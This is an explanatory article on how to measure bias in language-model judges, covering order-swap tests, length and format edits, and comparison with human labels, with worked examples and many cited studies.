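# Measuring bias in AI judges: controlled edits and comparison with human labels

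## What an AI judge is and what counts as bias in one

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the output of another AI system, the target. Developers use judges because open-ended output, such as an essay or a support chat, has no answer key for a simple program to check it against, and because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Judges rank models on public leaderboards and supply the reward signal that trains new ones. Developers also use them in safety testing. Anthropic, for example, has had a judge model score simulated conversations for misaligned behaviour in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a judge favours some feature unrelated to the quality under test, the error affects all of these uses.

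### What a judge reads and returns

Suppose a parcel company wants to choose whichever of two chat assistants, target A and target B, is more honest with customers. It has a transcript from each, meaning the full record of one conversation, including the assistant's look-ups in the order database. In both, a customer asks about a missing parcel that the database lists as lost. Target A says the parcel is lost but doesn't mention the customer's right to a refund. Target B doesn't mention it either, says the parcel is "probably lost", and ends with a warm apology.

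The judge receives instructions, a scoring guide and one or both transcripts. The guide here runs from 1, for outright deception, to 10, for an assistant that says only true things and withholds nothing the customer needs. Tone should not affect the score. In single-item judging, the judge reads one transcript and returns a number, perhaps 7 for A and, in a separate run, 6 for B. In pairwise judging, it reads both together and picks the more honest one or declares a tie. Most judges also write a short explanation, and a judge of long transcripts may return much more. One example is the judge in Petri, the tool that Anthropic uses in those assessments. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, part of Petri's documentation, this judge scores each of many traits from 1 to 10, cites numbered messages for every score above 1, and writes a summary.

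*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes drawbacks of both formats. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of targets, so 10 targets make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Single scores avoid that growth, but they may miss a small difference between two targets and may change when the judge model does.

The scoring guide can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six small and mid-sized model configurations grade open-ended exam answers against the official scoring material. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2%. Lin then removed some of the scoring material for twelve of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable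 difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 0.074 of full marks and reduced the share of score variation that reflected real differences between answers from 0.888 to 0.628. A measured bias is therefore a property of a model and its instructions together, and may not carry over to the same model with another guide.

The study of judge bias took shape in 2023. Wang and colleagues posted *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* that May. In June, Zheng and colleagues, who cite that paper, released MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, along with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Their paper popularized three terms: position bias, a preference for the answer in a certain place; verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, which many later papers call length bias; and self-enhancement bias, a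 judge's preference for its own answers, now usually called self-preference. The paper also gave AI judges credibility by finding that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Counting ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

### Bias, noise and plain inaccuracy

Write f(x) for the score that the judge gives to an input x. Pick a feature that the guide rules out, such as the warm apology, and make a second version x′ that has the apology and is otherwise identical. This change is a counterfactual edit: it alters one feature and holds fixed everything that bears on the verdict. The judge's bias for that feature is

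bias = average of [ f(x′) − f(x) ]

over many transcripts. If the judge gives target A's transcript a 7 as it stands and 8.5 with an apology at the end, that is a single observation of +1.5. In pairwise judging f(x) can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the bias is then a change in win rate.

Other papers use the same quantity under different names. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an unbiased judge as one that gives the same expected score before and after any transformation that preserves the content and logic of an answer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models, which are judges that output a bare number, often for use in training. It borrows the term "average treatment effect" from causal inference and explains why the edit is necessary. If the parcel company only compared the average score of apologetic transcripts with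 that of the rest, a perfectly fair judge might still score the apologetic ones higher, because assistants that apologise may also be the ones that own up to mistakes.

Noise is variation in the verdict when the same judge sees the same input again. It might score target A's transcript 7, then 6, then 8. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words, does not eliminate noise. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran seven judges at temperature zero, and the judges repeated their own scores on 64% to 98% of items, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

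A judge can also be inaccurate without being noisy or biased. It may overlook a false statement in one transcript and see a nonexistent contradiction in another. Such mistakes can recur on every run, unlike noise, and unlike bias they have no common direction and are not caused by an irrelevant feature. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier benchmarks for classifying such failures as bias. One of their examples is a judge that prefers an answer giving 7 as the square root of 36. The judge could make this arithmetic error without being swayed by the answer's presentation.

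A simple model puts the pieces together:

score = deserved score + bias (if the feature is present) + misreading of this transcript + noise of this run

Now suppose target A's transcripts deserve 7 on average and target B's deserve 6, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Target B always apologises and target A never does. The table gives the chance that the judge wrongly ranks B above A, for a judge with no bias toward apologies and for one with a bias of +1.5 points.

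| Scores averaged per target | Chance of wrong ranking, no bias | Chance of wrong ranking, bias of +1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 59% |
| 25 | 1% | 88% |
| 100 | about one in a million | 99% |

Averaging reduces the noise, whose standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of scores, but it doesn't reduce the bias. Target B's average settles at 7.5 instead of 6, and more data only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Misreadings behave like noise as long as each score comes from a different transcript. If the company scored one transcript 100 times, the same misreading would affect all 100 scores.

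A bias reverses a ranking only when it affects one assistant more than the other. If both assistants had apologised, both averages would have risen by 1.5 and A would still lead, although B would now reach a pass mark of 7. This supports Meridian Labs' advice to compare differences between runs and distrust the absolute scores. The advice holds to the extent that the two targets share the features the judge likes.

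Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, work out the same point for a whole benchmark. Take n questions, m answers to each, and K judges drawn from a panel of P. The variance of a target's average score is then

σ²(question)/n + σ²(answer)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(judge)/K] × (P − K)/(P − 1)

Adding questions shrinks the first three terms, but only adding judges shrinks the last, which comes from some judges being more lenient than others towards that target. This effect was large when five models scored one another's MT-Bench answers, and three different models took first place depending on which one was judging. Zhu and colleagues cancel these differences by rotating judges across questions. But they measure each judge against the panel's average, so a preference for apologies that all five judges shared would remain in the result.

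As Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, measurement theory treats noise as a problem of reliability and bias as a problem of validity. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two judges that had self-agreement above 0.95 but a strong position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer, for example, would be perfectly repeatable despite its bias.

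### Two ways to measure bias

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why a team cannot assess a judge using only a statistic computed from its verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists, and Zhu computed KR-20, a standard measure of how consistent a test's items are with one another. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on verdicts known to contain no errors, so it described the set of answers and carried almost no information about the judge. Zhu concludes that any statement about a judge needs either correct labels or deliberately varied conditions. Each of the two main families of method supplies one of these.

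**Counterfactual edits** vary the conditions and do not require a correct answer. The company does not have to know that target A's transcript deserves a 7, only that an apology cannot change the score it deserves. The method assumes that the edit changed nothing relevant, which is a safer assumption for some edits than for others. Xu and colleagues use seven kinds of edit. Four add a line around the answer, such as a note that most reviewers liked it, and leave the answer's text identical. In the other three, a language model alters the text itself. A model asked to add warmth might also correct typos or soften "lost" to "seems to be lost", and that softening bears directly on honesty.

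Researchers have tried to reduce this problem in two ways. Reber and colleagues have a model remove the feature and then put it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both texts carry the rewriter's habits. The habits cancel if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the feature. Zhou and colleagues have a second, stronger model re-judge each edited pair, and they discard pairs in which it no longer prefers the better answer. This left 291 of the 500 pairs sampled for their length test. The filter removes botched edits, but the second model is also a judge and may discard the pairs that trigger a bias it shares with the judge being tested.

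Noise cancels out of the average of f(x′) − f(x), but many papers report a flip rate, the share of items on which the verdict changes after the edit, and noise alone produces flips. Kim and colleagues renumbered a five-point scale so that 1 meant excellent, converted the scores back, and checked how often they matched the originals. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B's scores matched 80.8% of the time and gpt-5.4's matched 81.9%. With the scale unchanged, Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time and gpt-5.4 only 86.2%. So although the two models had similar match rates after the renumbering, it had lowered Gemma's by 17 points and gpt-5.4's by only four.

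The direction of the flips gives another check, since pure noise should turn right verdicts wrong about as often as it turns wrong ones right. Across the twelve kinds of edit that Zhou and colleagues tried, GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a clear lean toward error. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291. Most of its flips offset each other, leaving a net shift of about 2% of its 4,504 items, although 10% of its correct verdicts became wrong.

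**Comparison with people** measures how often the judge's verdicts match human verdicts on the same items, or computes Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. This can expose errors that nobody thought to test for. In Zhu's experiment, where the correct verdicts were known from how the answers were built, the judge credited 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and refused 0.1% of those it contained. An edit test would probably have missed this general leniency, because it has no feature to edit in or out.

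A mismatch with the labels does not show what caused it, though. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with itself on 98.2% of verdicts and with the benchmark's scoring on 56.2%. Noise cannot explain a gap that wide, but the error could be in the judge, the benchmark or both.

The method also assumes that the labels are good. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt this for much of the field, where studies often define their criteria loosely or not at all. They found researchers comparing judges with human ratings of "fluency" while using definitions that the human raters had never seen. Bias is harder to spot when the judge and the human raters share it. If the parcel company's reviewers are swayed by apologies, a judge with the same bias will agree with them closely. Lin avoided human raters by adding answer sheets whose marks were known in advance. Blank sheets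 scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. This tests the judge at the two ends of the scale, but most real disputes are about answers in the middle.

### Irrelevant according to whom

In both families, the scoring guide determines what should not count. Under a guide for courtesy, the apology that misled the honesty judge would deserve points. Length is the most common source of difficulty. If the company scored its transcripts for completeness, a reply that explained the refund procedure would be longer and would deserve a higher score. In Lin's exam data, longer answers to a question earned higher marks, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but they also covered more of what the guide required, and Lin found no extra reward for length itself. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes some pairs in which the longer answer adds mostly filler and others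 in which it is more complete. A good judge should prefer the longer answer only in the second kind of pair.

A judge's instructions do not always make clear whether a preference for longer answers counts as bias. In their pairwise instructions for MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider "level of detail" and, a few lines later, not to let length influence it. Their single-answer instructions also mention detail but contain no warning about length. A judge that prefers longer answers therefore violates the pairwise instructions but arguably follows the single-answer ones.

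An edit that is superficial in one setting can be a real flaw in another. To test whether judges defer to authority, Xu and colleagues have a model insert a plausible academic citation into an answer, and they treat the addition as surface framing. In the parcel company's transcripts, a made-up citation would be a false statement to a customer, and a judge of honesty should mark it down.

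## Swapping the order of two answers

Researchers measure position bias by swapping the order of two answers. This is the cleanest counterfactual edit in use because it leaves the text of both answers unchanged, unlike adding a made-up citation.

### Running the test

Suppose the parcel company has 100 pairs of transcripts, each with one conversation from target A and one from target B about the same complaint. The judge reads a pair with A's transcript first and picks the more honest one. In a fresh run, it does the same with B's transcript first. The company then converts each verdict from a position ("first" or "second") to a target (A or B). A judge that replies "the first one" both times has picked A once and B once, which is easy to miss because the replies match.

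If the judge may not declare a tie, every pair ends in one of three ways: the same target wins in both orders, the first slot wins both times, or the second slot wins both times. Let N be the number of pairs, F the number on which the first slot wins both times, and S the number on which the second slot does. Then

flip rate = (F + S) / N

net position bias = (first slot's share of all verdicts) − 0.5 = (F − S) / 2N

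A pair with a consistent winner gives each slot one win, so it cancels out of the net bias. The net bias can never exceed half the flip rate. Here are the results for two imaginary judges:

| | Same winner in both orders | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Flip rate | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40% | 0.10 |
| Judge Y | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 0 |

Both judges reverse themselves on 40 pairs, but only Judge X favours one slot. Judge Y's results match those expected from a judge that chose the same answer in both orders on 20 pairs and picked at random each time on the other 80. Random picks would select the same answer twice on about 40 of those 80 pairs, the first slot twice on about 20, and the second slot twice on about 20. Chance is a poor explanation for Judge X's results. If each of its 40 reversals were equally likely to favour either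 slot, 30 or more would favour the first only about once in 900 tries.

The swap works only if the instructions treat order as irrelevant and neither answer refers to the other (for example, "as the reply above explains"). If the prompt calls the first answer "Assistant A", swapping the answers also swaps their labels, so a bias toward the letter A would look the same as a bias toward the first position.

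### Separating position bias from noise

To find out whether Judge Y is choosing at random, the company has to run it again with the answers in the same order. For a given pair, let p be the chance that the judge picks target A when A comes first, and q the chance that it picks A when A comes second.

chance of a reversal after a swap = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

chance of a reversal on a same-order repeat, averaged over both orders = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

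difference = (p − q)²

For a judge that picks at random, p and q are both one half, so the chance of a reversal is 50% both after a swap and on a repeat, and the difference is zero. For a judge that always picks the first slot, p is 1 and q is 0, so it reverses after every swap and never on a repeat. A flip rate is therefore weak evidence of position bias until one subtracts the repeat-run rate for the same pairs. The net bias on a single pair is (p − q)/2, which can be positive or negative. When averaged over many pairs, a leaning toward the first slot on some can cancel a leaning toward the second on others, but the squared difference, (p − q)², still counts both.

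In 2024 Shi and colleagues included a repeat-run check in a study of position bias that is also titled *Judging the Judges*. Their *repetition stability* is the share of repeated runs that return the most common verdict, averaged over items. Their *position consistency* is one minus the flip rate. *Preference fairness* runs from −1, for a judge that always takes the first slot, to +1, for one that always takes the second. The formula weights each count by its share of the reversals and then rescales the result:

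S × S/(F + S) − F × F/(F + S)

This simplifies to S − F. After rescaling, preference fairness is the net position bias multiplied by −2, and Judge X would score −0.2.

GPT-4's results on MT-Bench show why all three measures are useful. Its stability was 0.97, its consistency 0.82 and its fairness 0.02. With three repeats per item, a stability of 0.97 means that two identical runs disagree about 6% of the time, while swapping the answers reversed 18% of verdicts. The comparison is rough because Shi and colleagues measured stability on only a sample of the pairs, but it suggests that GPT-4 had a real preference for the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, and that these preferences almost cancelled out.

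Some papers use "flip rate" for repeat runs alone, and they calculate it in different ways. Suppose ten identical runs split 8 to 2. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) counts the runs outside the majority, which gives 20%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) counts the pairs of runs that disagree, which gives 16 out of 45, or 36%. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models judge 29 closely matched pairs 50 times each and found an average flip rate of 13.6%. But the order of the answers varied at random across the 50 runs, so that figure includes both noise and position effects.

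### How strong the bias is

Norman and colleagues provide the broadest set of measurements, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments made in March and April 2026. They used three protocols. The agreement protocol compares a single verdict per item with the benchmark's label. The consistency protocol repeats each item three to five times and shows the pair in both orders. The bias audit also uses both orders, and measures the share of wins that go to the answer shown first and the effect of length. They ran all judges at temperature zero and switched off or minimized built-in reasoning where possible.

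Net position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows four judges that went through both the consistency protocol and the bias audit. Self-agreement here is a chance-corrected coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Self-agreement on repeats | Flip rate | Net bias (either direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
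| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |

Qwen and Minimax are real counterparts of Judge X and Judge Y. Their flip rates are almost equal, but Qwen's net bias is nearly ten times as large. Noise between repeat runs helps to explain the difference. Individual Minimax runs matched the majority verdict of its three runs 94.3% of the time, which implies that two runs disagree on about 11% of items. Noise could therefore account for more than half of Minimax's 18.1% flip rate. For Qwen, the same calculation gives at most 1%, so nearly all of its reversals come from the change in order. Gemini 2.5 Flash follows the same pattern as Qwen.

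Under the definitions above, a judge's net bias cannot exceed half its flip rate, but Qwen's reported bias exceeds its limit of 0.095, and several other judges exceed theirs. The likely reason is ties, which MT-Bench allows. Norman and colleagues define the bias as the distance between the first slot's win rate and 0.5, but do not explain how they count ties. If a tie counts as a failure to win, a judge with no slot preference that calls 10% of pairs ties would show a bias of 0.05. The large gap between Qwen and Minimax probably reflects a real difference, but small gaps between judges may not.

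The same project shows how a benchmark can hide position bias. RewardBench consists of pairs of answers, one of which is known to be preferred. Its standard loading script always puts the preferred answer in slot A, so a judge that always replied "A" would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers before using the benchmark.

Other measurements of position bias vary widely. Soumik's 2026 paper, also titled *Judging the Judges*, found position bias at or below 0.04. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Zhang, Meng and colleagues had three judges compare summaries of the same news article in both orders, with ties allowed. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 of the 1,000 pairs sampled. On 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second, and on one it chose whichever came first. Order affected 329 pairs for GPT-4o-mini, which also leaned toward the second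 summary, and 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had a much weaker lean.

BayesJudge is a statistical model that estimates quality and position together. Each pair has a quality difference θ, positive if answer A is better, and each judge has a position bias β, positive if it favours the first slot. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge picks A are

A shown first: 2θ + 2β

A shown second: 2θ − 2β

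Adding the two lines isolates θ, and subtracting them isolates β. With only one order, log-odds of 2 could mean that A is better (θ = 1, β = 0) or that the judge favors the first slot (θ = 0, β = 1), and no amount of data in that order could distinguish the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues estimate β at −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These values imply that when two summaries are equally good, the one shown second wins about 99%, 76% and 55% of the time, respectively, excluding ties. The method may understate strong biases. In a test on simulated data, it estimated β at 1.40 for a judge whose true value was 2.0.

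### Why the results differ

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the most extreme result, but its bias is not always that large. Norman and colleagues measured a net bias of only 0.041 when they tested it on MT-Bench. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) also tested the model, using research proposals. The study took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and planted one methodological flaw in a copy of each. The judge must pick the sounder design and cannot declare a tie. The test has 1,858 pairs, and the typical edit changes 2% of a text of about 1,050 words.

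| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge of | Measured by | Ties allowed | Pairs affected by order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | Norman and colleagues | yes | 12% |
| Original and tampered research proposals | Ebadian and colleagues | no | 30% |
| News summaries | Zhang and colleagues | yes | 91% |

Flip rates depend partly on how close the two answers are in quality. Even a judge with a strong slot preference may choose a plainly better answer in both orders, but a small preference is enough to decide the verdict when the answers are nearly equal. The two texts in each Tampered ML pair are almost identical. Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders, which made the benchmark harder and raised its flip rates because judges had been consistent on those pairs. Flip rates on Tampered ML range from 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 47% for Claude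 Opus 4.6, which reversed its verdict on only 3.8% of MT-Bench pairs.

How close a pair is also depends on the judge, since a toss-up for a weaker model may have an obvious winner for a stronger one. Norman and colleagues repeated their test on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B found the right answer 66% of the time, and its flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time, and its flip rate fell to 2.2%.

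Shi and colleagues likewise found that judges were more consistent when the quality gap was larger, and that length had little effect on consistency. However, they measured the gap from the judges' own win rates, counting each reversal as half a win for each model. If a judge reverses itself on 40% of a model's comparisons, that model's win rate must be between 20% and 80%, however good the model is. Some of the relationship they found therefore comes from how they measured the gap. The JudgeBench results are better evidence because its labels do not come from the judge.

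Ayyagari's results fit this account but do not test it directly. Four judges repeated identical comparisons ten times at temperature zero, and the chance that two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower bounds, since the cloud provider may have returned some stored replies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, all the disagreement on one benchmark came from 12.5% of the comparisons, on which two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Noise measured on easy pairs would therefore be a poor control for a swap test on hard ones.

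In a pilot with 80 prompts, Ayyagari swapped the order of answers from a stronger and a weaker Gemini model. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a repeat-run disagreement rate of 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same Gemini model won overall in every run. The similar disagreement rates are weak evidence against position bias, because a judge that always chose the first slot would have a rate of zero in both orders. The consistent winner is more informative, but a clearly better model might still win despite a moderate slot preference. Ayyagari acknowledges this limit and did not swap near-equal pairs at scale. The main experiment always showed the reference answer first, so a judge that favoured the second slot would have inflated every candidate's win rate.

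The task can change the direction of the bias as well as its size. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 leaned very slightly toward the second answer on MT-Bench and toward the first on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. On Tampered ML, models that chose correctly in only one order often did so when the sound proposal came first, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned toward the second answer on summaries. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make results worse on another.

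A judge that sees no difference between two answers must still pick a slot unless it can declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot show how often this happens. If A wins 60% of forced choices, the rater may prefer A on 60% of pairs and B on 40%, or may prefer A on 30% and B on 20% and find the rest equal. Forced choice could explain part of the high flip rates on Tampered ML, but not the results on the summaries, where Claude Haiku 4.5 could declare a tie and usually chose the second slot instead. Many of those summaries seem to have been hard to separate, since the entropy of the votes from eight human raters was about 63% of its maximum. None of these studies varied the closeness of the answers, the task and the tie option one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the flip rates.

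### Counting a disagreement as a tie

A common remedy is to run both orders and call the pair a tie if the verdicts conflict. Zheng and colleagues used this rule in their work on MT-Bench, and Shi and colleagues adopted it. Its effect on a win rate depends on whether and how ties are counted. Suppose that 40 of Judge X's 60 consistent verdicts went to target A and 20 to target B.

| Scoring method | Target A's win rate |
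|---|---|
| One order, A always first | 70% |
| One order, B always first | 50% |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as half a win | 60% |
| Both orders, disagreements dropped | 67% |
| Both orders, only consistent wins count | 40% |

With a single order, A is either well ahead or level, depending on which target's answer came first. Counting each disagreement between the two orders as half a win gives 60%, the average of the two orders, so the judge's overall preference for one position no longer helps either target. This method requires a second run for every pair, and it moves the win rate toward 50% as the judge becomes less consistent. Win rates from different judges are therefore hard to compare, because the same target will look less dominant under a judge that often changes its verdict when the order is swapped. Dropping the disagreements avoids this shift but leaves out the closest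 pairs, so the remaining sample may overstate the leader's advantage.

This rule can produce a tie even when one answer is better. On Tampered ML, it would turn 47% of Claude Opus 4.6's comparisons into ties because the model chose correctly in one order and picked the flawed design in the other. Ebadian and colleagues had another model read Opus 4.6's explanations for the correct choices. In 92% of them, Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw and why it mattered, and the rule would discard that finding.

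### Consistent in both orders and still wrong

A swap test does not need reference labels, but without them it cannot measure accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound proposal in both orders on 43% of the Tampered ML pairs and in only one order on 47%. On the remaining 10% or so, it chose the tampered version both times, which would pass a swap test. Some of these verdicts may not be errors, since only an estimated 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, according to a human check, but a swap test cannot distinguish those from real errors. Similarly, a judge that always chose the longer answer would have a flip rate of zero, so Norman and colleagues measured the effect of length separately and found little.

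Single-item scoring has no order to swap, but it may make the judge less accurate. On 1,000 of the Tampered ML pairs, Ebadian and colleagues had models score each proposal alone three times, from 0 to 100, and checked whether the sound proposal had the higher average. Every model was less accurate than in pairwise judging, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, which could have gained the most from removing the order, dropped the least. Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy, 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Whether a model got a pair right in one format was only weakly correlated with whether it did in the other (0.17 to 0.26).

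## Changing length and format while keeping the content

Swapping two answers leaves the wording of both unchanged. It is harder to change an answer's length without changing its content, because extra words usually add information. Suppose the parcel company wants a longer version of target A's statement that the parcel is lost, with nothing new in it. A rewriter might produce "I have checked our order database and can confirm that your parcel is lost." The added words tell the customer where the news comes from, and a judge of honesty could reasonably reward that, even though most readers would call them padding. Shortening can change the content too, since cutting the single word "probably" from target B's "probably lost" makes the reply more accurate.

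Researchers can correlate length with the verdicts on existing answers, fit a regression to estimate what the verdicts would be at equal length, or rewrite the answers.

### Correlations in existing answers

Norman and colleagues used the simplest design. For each MT-Bench pair, they measured how much longer the first answer was than the second, then computed the Pearson correlation between this difference and the verdict. The correlation was tiny for all 21 judges, from 0.0004 for Minimax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. Length therefore accounted for at most about 0.01% of the variation in a judge's verdicts (the square of the correlation), whereas the paper cites figures of 20% to 40% from the 2023 literature. Norman and colleagues conclude that teams checking a judge no longer need to prioritize length bias under standard pairwise instructions, but warn that they tried only one set of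 instructions and one measure of length.

As with the apologetic transcripts, a fair judge's scores will correlate positively with length if better answers tend to be longer. Conversely, if weak models tend to write longer answers, a judge that prefers length may show no correlation, because the poor quality of those answers offsets the preference.

### Win rates at equal length

AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, became known for favouring models that write at length. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected its results with a regression. The question they wanted to answer was what the win rate would be if the model's answers and the baseline's had the same length. Their model of the judge is

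log-odds that the model wins = θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, φ is the effect of length, d is the difference in length between the two responses to an instruction, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The formula divides d by s and applies the tanh function, which levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term lets the model's advantage grow or shrink with the instruction's difficulty, γ. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero for every instruction and average the predicted chances of winning to get the length-controlled win rate.

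For the parcel company, suppose target B's replies are usually one standard deviation longer than target A's, with θ = −0.2 for B, φ = 0.8 and no effect of difficulty. The log-odds of a win for B are −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.41, which gives a win rate of 60%. With d at zero, the log-odds are −0.2 and the win rate is 45%, so in this example B leads only because its replies are longer.

Correcting for length made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

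Neither result shows that φ measures bias alone. If target B's longer replies win because they explain how to claim a refund, φ includes the value of that explanation, and setting d to zero removes it along with any unfair advantage. The regression also needs the length difference to vary across instructions. If B's replies were always much longer than A's, tanh(d/s) would be close to 1 on every instruction, and the regression could not separate the effects of θ and φ.

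Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire*, which presents a method for combining the scores of several judges, that this kind of ambiguity can survive any amount of data. They consider the model

x = uq + vc

where x is the list of scores that the judges give an answer, q is its quality, c is a surface feature, and u and v describe how strongly each judge responds to the two. If q and c are independent with the same normal distribution, and u and v are perpendicular and of equal length, then rotating u and v together produces exactly the same distribution of scores. An analyst who sees only the scores cannot tell which direction is quality. AlpacaEval's regression is better placed, since it measures length directly, but it still cannot separate length from any quality that comes with it.

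A rewrite supplies the missing information if it changes c by an amount δ and leaves q unchanged. Subtracting the old scores from the new ones then gives vδ plus noise, because the quality term cancels. If the rewrite also changes q, the difference includes the effect of that change.

### Padding, cutting and reformatting

Soumik tested five judges with this third design in *Judging the Judges*, using 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, general facts and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer to each question and then an expanded version, with instructions to elaborate but add no new facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. A fair judge should call each pair a tie, so Soumik defines a signed bias score:

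b = P(judge prefers the target answer) − P(judge prefers the other answer)

In this formula, "target" means the answer with the feature under test, here the longer one. Ties count only in the denominator. If a judge chose the longer answer on 30 pairs and the shorter on 10, with 10 ties, its score would be (30 − 10)/50 = +0.40.

A second set of 25 pairs tests whether judges still reward length when the extra words add content. Each pair contains a thorough answer and the same answer cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. The thorough answers average 485 words.

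The third set tests format with 50 pairs, each presenting the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that a preference for one position would not be mistaken for a preference for markdown. The table shows the results with a minimal prompt, next to the correlations that Norman and colleagues found for the same five models.

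| Judge | Bias toward longer answer (padded pairs) | Chose the complete answer (cut pairs) | Bias toward markdown | Length–verdict correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

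These figures contradict one of the paper's four main claims, that all the judges prefer concise answers on the padded pairs. The claim is probably left over from an earlier analysis. Soumik explains that the original calculation confused the longer answer with the answer in a particular slot.

With 50 pairs and no ties, the standard error of b is about 0.14. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are about three standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score is borderline. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 means the shorter answer won six more times than the longer one, which could easily be luck unless nearly all the other pairs were ties. The evidence supports a preference for longer answers in two or three judges but does not establish that Claude prefers shorter ones.

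A judge that always chose the longer answer would get all the cut pairs right, so a high score on them does not rule out length bias in Llama or Gemini. It does show that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o do not simply favour short answers.

In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the base answer as the longer one, which gives the right sign, but the longer text was then not the padded one. For the remaining pairs, Soumik does not report checking whether the padding added new information. It is difficult to nearly triple a 64-word answer without explaining anything further, so part of Llama's +0.44 may be a reasonable preference for a fuller explanation.

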